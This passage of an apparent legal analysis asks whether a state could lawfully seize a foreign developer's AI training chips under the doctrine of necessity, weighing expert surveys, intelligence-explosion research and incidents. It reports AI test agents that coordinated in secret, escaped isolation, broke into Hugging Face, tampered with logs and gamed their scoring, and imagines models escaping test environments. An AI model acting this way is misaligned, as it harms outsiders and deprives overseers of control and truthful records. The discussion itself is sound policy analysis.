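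Schaller and Lahmann would like similar rules for cyber emergencies. Schaller would begin with a voluntary code on matters such as consultation and information sharing, because a binding treaty would take too long. Lahmann accepts that specific rules cannot cover every emergency. He mentions a German law that let the state shoot down hijacked passenger planes. Germany's constitutional court struck it down, even though such a hijacking could kill thousands.

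A treaty of this kind works best for dangers that states have already seen. In 1973 governments extended the oil convention to a list of other harmful substances. A state may also act against an unlisted substance, but it must then establish that the substance could reasonably pose a comparable grave and imminent danger.

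## Would a claim based on catastrophic AI risk succeed today?

States have not agreed on when they may interfere with another country's AI development, as they have for leaking tankers, so a government that broke an obligation in order to stop a project it thought dangerous would probably have to plead necessity. It could cite leading researchers who think AI may destroy humanity, and AI systems that have already broken into a company's computers. On the evidence of late 2026, a plea based on the risk of extinction would fail on the strict reading and very probably on the evidence-based one. A plea based on cyberattacks would have better evidence but would face other difficulties.

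### The seized chips

Suppose that in December 2026 a cargo plane carrying 20,000 specialised chips for training large AI models lands to refuel in a state that is bound by treaty to let its neighbour's goods pass. The chips belong to an AI developer in the neighbouring state. The developer needs them to train a new model, which it wants to take over most of its AI research. Customs officers seize the chips, and the transit state's government defends the seizure by arguing that the training run threatens human survival.

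The treaty has no security exception. Such an exception might have excused the seizure without proof of an imminent peril, as Article XI did for Argentina. Nobody used force. Human survival is an essential interest and no harm could be graver than extinction, so the dispute is mainly about whether the transit state proved that there was an imminent peril and whether it had another way to respond.

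The government has to connect these particular chips with the end of humanity. On one common account, the run would produce a model that can do AI research largely without people. AI would then improve extremely fast, its developers would lose control of it, and the uncontrolled systems would kill everyone. If a tribunal gave each of these four steps an even chance once the previous one had happened, the probability of extinction would be

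p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06.

For p to reach 95 per cent, each step would have to be almost 99 per cent likely. AI might also kill people in other ways, for instance by helping somebody design a virus, so a calculation that covers only one path can understate the danger. But the government would need evidence for those other paths as well.

### What a 10 per cent estimate measures

For an overall probability, the government would probably turn to AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 wording of the main question on catastrophe, which is about the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*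 (2026), the median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. If five researchers answer 0, 0, 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the median is 10 per cent. It is also 10 per cent if they answer 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 per cent, so the median doesn't show how much the researchers disagree.

Astronomers calculated NASA's figure of 3.1 per cent for the asteroid 2024 YR4 from measured positions and well-tested laws of motion, and they can check their method against other asteroids. The AI researchers gave their personal judgments, because there are no past cases of superhuman AI from which to calculate a survival rate. Portfolio reports that the survey urges caution because even experts may judge such risks poorly.

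The answers also depend on who replies and how the question is worded, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about expert surveys in general. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take its survey, and about a tenth responded. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where it looked for names. Respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to these two questions. At a public event at Harvard, an audience that had chosen to come and hear about the subject put the risk of catastrophe at about 50 per cent on average before the discussion began.

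Collecting more sources that repeat the same figure would not help either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. He warns that their answers are not independent judgments and probably echo published polls in their training data.

Even as a summary of opinion, the survey gives the plea weak support. The question sets no deadline, so the answers don't show that the peril is imminent. It covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and it concerns all future AI, not one training run. If the total risk were 10 per cent and came equally from twenty runs, each would carry a risk of about half a per cent. The government could fairly reply that respondents may have assumed that regulators would intervene, in which case the danger without intervention would be higher. But the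 survey doesn't show how much higher it would be.

The researchers also gave their answers in December 2024, two years before the plane landed. AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime, so the figures might be too low, or newer evidence might have reassured some of the respondents.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers in a December 2024 survey, almost certainly the same one, put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. If these are rough values for p(low) and p(high), the claim fails on the strict reading by a wide margin. It also fails on the evidence-based reading, unless the threshold t is as low as 1 per cent or the government can show why a tribunal should discard the low estimates. It would succeed under the wording that James Crawford considered and rejected, because nobody can reasonably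 rule out a risk that so many specialists take seriously.

### Insiders and sceptics

Some people who work on AI give higher figures and earlier dates. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

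These statements are about timing, which the survey question does not cover. The people who made them have seen systems that outsiders have not, and a warning that embarrasses the speaker's own employer is easier to believe than a boast. Still, Coxon's statement is mainly evidence of what he and his colleagues fear, and even well-informed fear is not enough. The government would have to obtain the test results and internal records that led them to worry.

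International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, as saying that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The transit state would rely on his first remark and the neighbouring state on his second.

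Other specialists think the case that AI will cause human extinction is weak. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could easily produce a virus capable of killing everyone, because a pathogen depends on many steps occurring in the right order and under the right conditions. Nate Soares, however, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill us all, tells the same outlet that he considers this the most likely outcome.

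Khlaaf's objection is strong against a percentage offered on its own, but researchers can test parts of the theory, such as whether a model resists its operators or how much it speeds up research. Xing's objection covers only one route to extinction. Neither objection shows that AI is safe, but neither has to, because the transit state bears the burden of proof.

A Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries suggests that the field is far from agreement on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others considered it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give an estimate. A tribunal would have to ask what evidence supports the higher figures, as with the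 chemical weapons off the fishing port.

Many AI researchers also worry more about other things. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 of them in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. It rightly adds that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can take a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about disinformation.

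### How good is the evidence for runaway progress?

The government could cite research as well as opinions to support the middle of its chain of events. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

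Better AI could add to the research workforce, which could then produce still better AI. Diminishing returns work against this, because the easy discoveries come first. Researchers summarise the balance in a number, r. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research effort to make the next one come faster, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

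They do not claim that this will happen. The estimates of r rest on limited data and simplified models. Evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would slow the process, and there is little direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it. They think AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure how far AI has automated AI research, and do not clearly understand what data they would need to measure the feedback.

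Chan and colleagues also report Anthropic's own figures, which show that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Extrapolations that they call tentative suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further, predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all" in the title of an update listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

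All this could help the transit state show that the triggering event was near, but it is much weaker evidence of extinction. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to bring large benefits, including new medicines, as well as dangers. They place the end of humanity "at the extreme" of what might follow if people lost control. Their sources on catastrophic outcomes include the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by Bengio. They also think society might have more time than the theory suggests, because AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general.

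A tribunal might treat their paper much as the Court treated the Hungarian Academy's report. Both contain serious warnings and recommend more measurement before anybody can make a confident forecast. The neighbouring state would quote the words "preliminary" and "much uncertainty". The transit state should insist that the tribunal read the rest of the paper, but the tribunal would still find no statement that catastrophe was likely, let alone certain.

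### What did the attack on Hugging Face prove?

The best evidence of actual danger comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but according to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

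OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and then game it.

This proves that such agents can leave a test environment and harm outsiders without being told to. A government that feared more such intrusions could point to a real victim, an outside investigation and a known sequence of events, without needing a theory about superhuman machines. If the same developer kept running similar agents behind similar barriers, it would be reasonable to predict another break-in.

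The step from this attack to extinction is much longer. The agents were trying to do well on a test, which did not require them to hurt anybody or keep themselves running for years. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could still investigate them. The attack is some evidence for the fear of extinction, because it shows that barriers can fail and that many agents can work together against their instructions. How strong that evidence is depends on how surprising the attack would have been if the fear were wrong.

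Suppose the tribunal first puts the chance that AI is on course for catastrophe at 10 per cent. It thinks an attack like this would have happened by now with a probability of 90 per cent if that were true, and 60 per cent if AI were merely unreliable. After learning of the attack, its estimate should be

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

With these invented figures, the attack raises the estimate from 10 to 14 per cent. The increase would be much larger if AI that is merely unreliable almost never behaved this way.

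A plea limited to cyber harm might fail because the harm must also be grave. Stealing a company's private information is serious, but it doesn't obviously threaten an essential interest of the transit state. The government would have to show that agents like these could shut down, for example, its hospitals or power grid, and that the developer's planned model was likely to do so. It would also have to explain why an incident at OpenAI is evidence about a different company in a different country.

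Forecasters expect AI to cause serious harm eventually. In May and June 2026, shortly before the attack, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. These figures are far above the estimates for extinction, mainly because the harm is much smaller. However, they cover any AI system anywhere over a quarter of a century, so they are little help in estimating the risk from one shipment of chips.

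### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI's statements about a later model show how evidence can come to support a fear. In August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber capability under its safety policy, Reuters reported. In September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level.

The August statement was a sensible basis for a safety policy. A company that restricts its own model because it might be dangerous bears most of the burden and can lift the restriction after further tests. But if a foreign government had seized OpenAI's property that month and tried to justify this by citing the statement, "cannot rule out" would have expressed almost exactly the apprehension of a possible peril that the Court rejected. The phrase also resembles the standard in Crawford's discarded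 draft.

By September a government could cite the developer's own finding, and the developer had little reason to exaggerate a danger that would limit its sales. The finding would be strong evidence of what the model could do, but whether anybody suffered a grave cyberattack would still depend on who had access, whether the safeguards worked and how well the targets defended themselves. A finding about hacking also does not support a claim that humanity will die out.

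The short interval between the two statements also gives some support to those who want a looser test. A government that waited for proof in August would have had it in September, which would have been fine if the company had not released the model by then. If it had, the proof might have come after the damage.

The transit state's chances therefore depend heavily on which harm it pleads. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a group of 272 experts considered another kind of harm, a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Late in 2025 they judged that, on current policies, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030.

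| What the transit state says will happen | Strict reading | Evidence-based reading |
|---|---|---|
| The training run will lead to human extinction | Fails | Very probably fails, since many experts give low figures and the high ones rest largely on judgment |
| AI will cause a catastrophe of the kind the 272 experts considered by 2030 | Fails | Probably fails, because the estimates are not about this run |
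| The developer's agents will break into outside computers | Possible if tests show that they almost always do | Strong on likelihood if the developer's agents and barriers resemble OpenAI's, but the harm may not be grave |

### A duty to regulate does not permit the seizure

The transit state might add that international law obliged it to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They argue that because the possible harm is so large, scientific uncertainty cannot justify failing to regulate.

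States may not have accepted so broad a duty, since the principle developed mainly in environmental law. If the argument is right, the transit state would have to regulate AI, but it could do so without breaking its treaty. It could pass laws for developers and data centres on its own territory, pay for safety research, and press other governments to do the same. Like any other duty of precaution, this one would not excuse breaching an obligation to another state.

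The facts on which Druzin and colleagues rely would even hurt the plea. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability of extinction. They write that most experts who warn of the danger do not claim that it is highly probable, only that the risk is unclear and so cannot be discounted. That uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions, but a government that cited it as proof of a grave and imminent peril would be admitting that it had not established one.

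Their argument could help the transit state in another way. If every state must regulate dangerous AI, the neighbouring state may have broken that duty by letting the developer go ahead without safeguards. The transit state could then try to defend the seizure as a countermeasure, which does not require an imminent peril. It would have to persuade a tribunal that the duty exists, that its neighbour broke it, and that the transit state was entitled to respond in this way, none of which would be easy.

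### Is the airport the last chance to act?

Chan and colleagues warn that if a state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage.

Sabotage of this kind is meant to happen before the rival has the system that makes it dangerous, so imminence is hard to prove. The danger is that the rival may gain a lead and may then abuse it, which depends on technical success and later political decisions. In that respect, it resembles the danger from the reservoir above Nagymaros.

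Supporters would do better to rely on the last-window test. Chan and colleagues conclude that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". If they are right, a government that waited to see the explosion before acting would be too late.

But that test also requires the harm to be very likely, and neither the survey nor the research on runaway progress shows that extinction is. The arrival of the chips is also not obviously the last opportunity to act. Leading training runs can take three months or more, and other governments could inspect the work during that time. Testers could also examine the model before the developer put it to use.

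The transit state has a reasonable answer to this. Once the chips leave its airport, it loses physical control over them and could stop the run only by getting the developer's government to help or by interfering inside another country. Since necessity cannot excuse force, the airport may well be the last place where this state can act without using force. A tribunal that adopted the last-window test should take that seriously, but it would still have to ask whether other states could act later, because the danger threatens them too and the transit state has no special right to be the one that prevents it.

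### Can others still prevent the harm?

Developers have shown that they can stop. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. SMARTmania reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development the same month, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this inadequate and said that companies could simply stop on their own.

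These pauses make it harder to call a catastrophe inevitable, but companies can resume whenever they like, and a pause at OpenAI doesn't bind the foreign developer that ordered the chips. If that developer had paused twice after failed safety tests, the neighbouring state could argue that the developer would probably pause again. The transit state's case would be stronger if the developer had refused to pause after an escape.

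The higher estimates often leave out this possibility. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent within three years, on the condition that there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That is the probability if nobody acts. The plea needs the probability if the transit state does not act, while everyone else behaves as they probably would. If the risk were 70 per cent without any outside action and 10 per cent with it, and there were an even chance that others would act, then

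p = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

The 272 experts made a similar distinction. They judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under current policies, but that only five still would if governments and companies adopted practical safeguards.

Politics could also change the figure quickly. In November 2026 the Democrats won the American midterm elections, and investors expected closer scrutiny of AI data centres. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* mentions a bill, not yet law, that would pause construction of new data centres until Congress passed safety laws. One executive told NDTV that capacity already under construction would probably keep new models coming through 2028. A tribunal could therefore treat some further AI progress as practically certain, as it could some future carbon emissions, without treating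 a catastrophe as equally certain.

Whether others could act also affects the "only way" condition. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The transit state may not be part of that dialogue, but it could ask one of the two governments to raise the planned run, particularly if the developer is American or Chinese. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. That difficulty would excuse a state for acting before the great powers had signed a treaty, but not for failing to contact its neighbour first.

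Chan and colleagues list several measures short of stopping a project, including independent audits, tests in tightly isolated environments, and procedures for pausing particular work in a data centre. The transit state could have asked for some of these before it seized the chips. It could also have held the chips for two weeks while inspectors visited the developer, which would still have breached the treaty but done far less harm than confiscation.

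The seizure must also reduce the danger, and it would hardly do so if the developer could buy replacement chips within a month or a competitor was about to train a similar model. A tribunal would be right to be suspicious if the transit state then installed the chips in its own data centre. A state racing to build the same technology might also have contributed to the peril it complained of.

### Evidence that would change the result

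If the median in the next survey rose from 10 to 30 per cent, it would add little to the government's case, because it would show the tribunal that more researchers were alarmed but not why. Forecasts would carry more weight if the same people had already made accurate predictions about nearer events, such as when AI would complete research projects lasting months. Even that would not prove that they could predict extinction.

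Better measurements of AI research would help with the early steps in the chain. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast their methods improve, and how they divide spending between people and computing power. With these data, independent researchers could estimate r far more reliably and check whether limited computing power was slowing progress. A well-supported finding that the planned run would push a developer past the threshold would connect the general theory to these specific chips.

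For the later steps, the government would need evidence about the developer's own systems. The most useful evidence would come from repeated tests, run by outsiders who published their methods, showing how often a model evaded its controls and what it did next. Unlike a survey of opinions, such tests measure actual frequencies.

Suppose that a month before the plane lands, outside testers run the developer's current model 50 times. In 40 trials it escapes from its test environment, and in two of them it shuts down simulated hospital networks. A 4 per cent chance of that in each trial may not sound like much. But if the developer plans to run the new model 100 times with the same weak barriers and access to real networks, and each run is independent and equally dangerous, the chance of at least one hospital shutdown is

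1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

With only two shutdowns in 50 trials, the true rate could be well below 4 per cent, so the tribunal would want many more trials before it relied on this figure. If more trials confirmed the rate, the danger could meet even the strict reading. The transit state's case would be stronger still if the developer's government had refused an inspection and no replacement chips were available for a year. The transit state should then hold the chips only until the developer had fixed its barriers, and offer to pay for the delay. It would not need to prove that humanity was about to die out in order to protect its hospitals.
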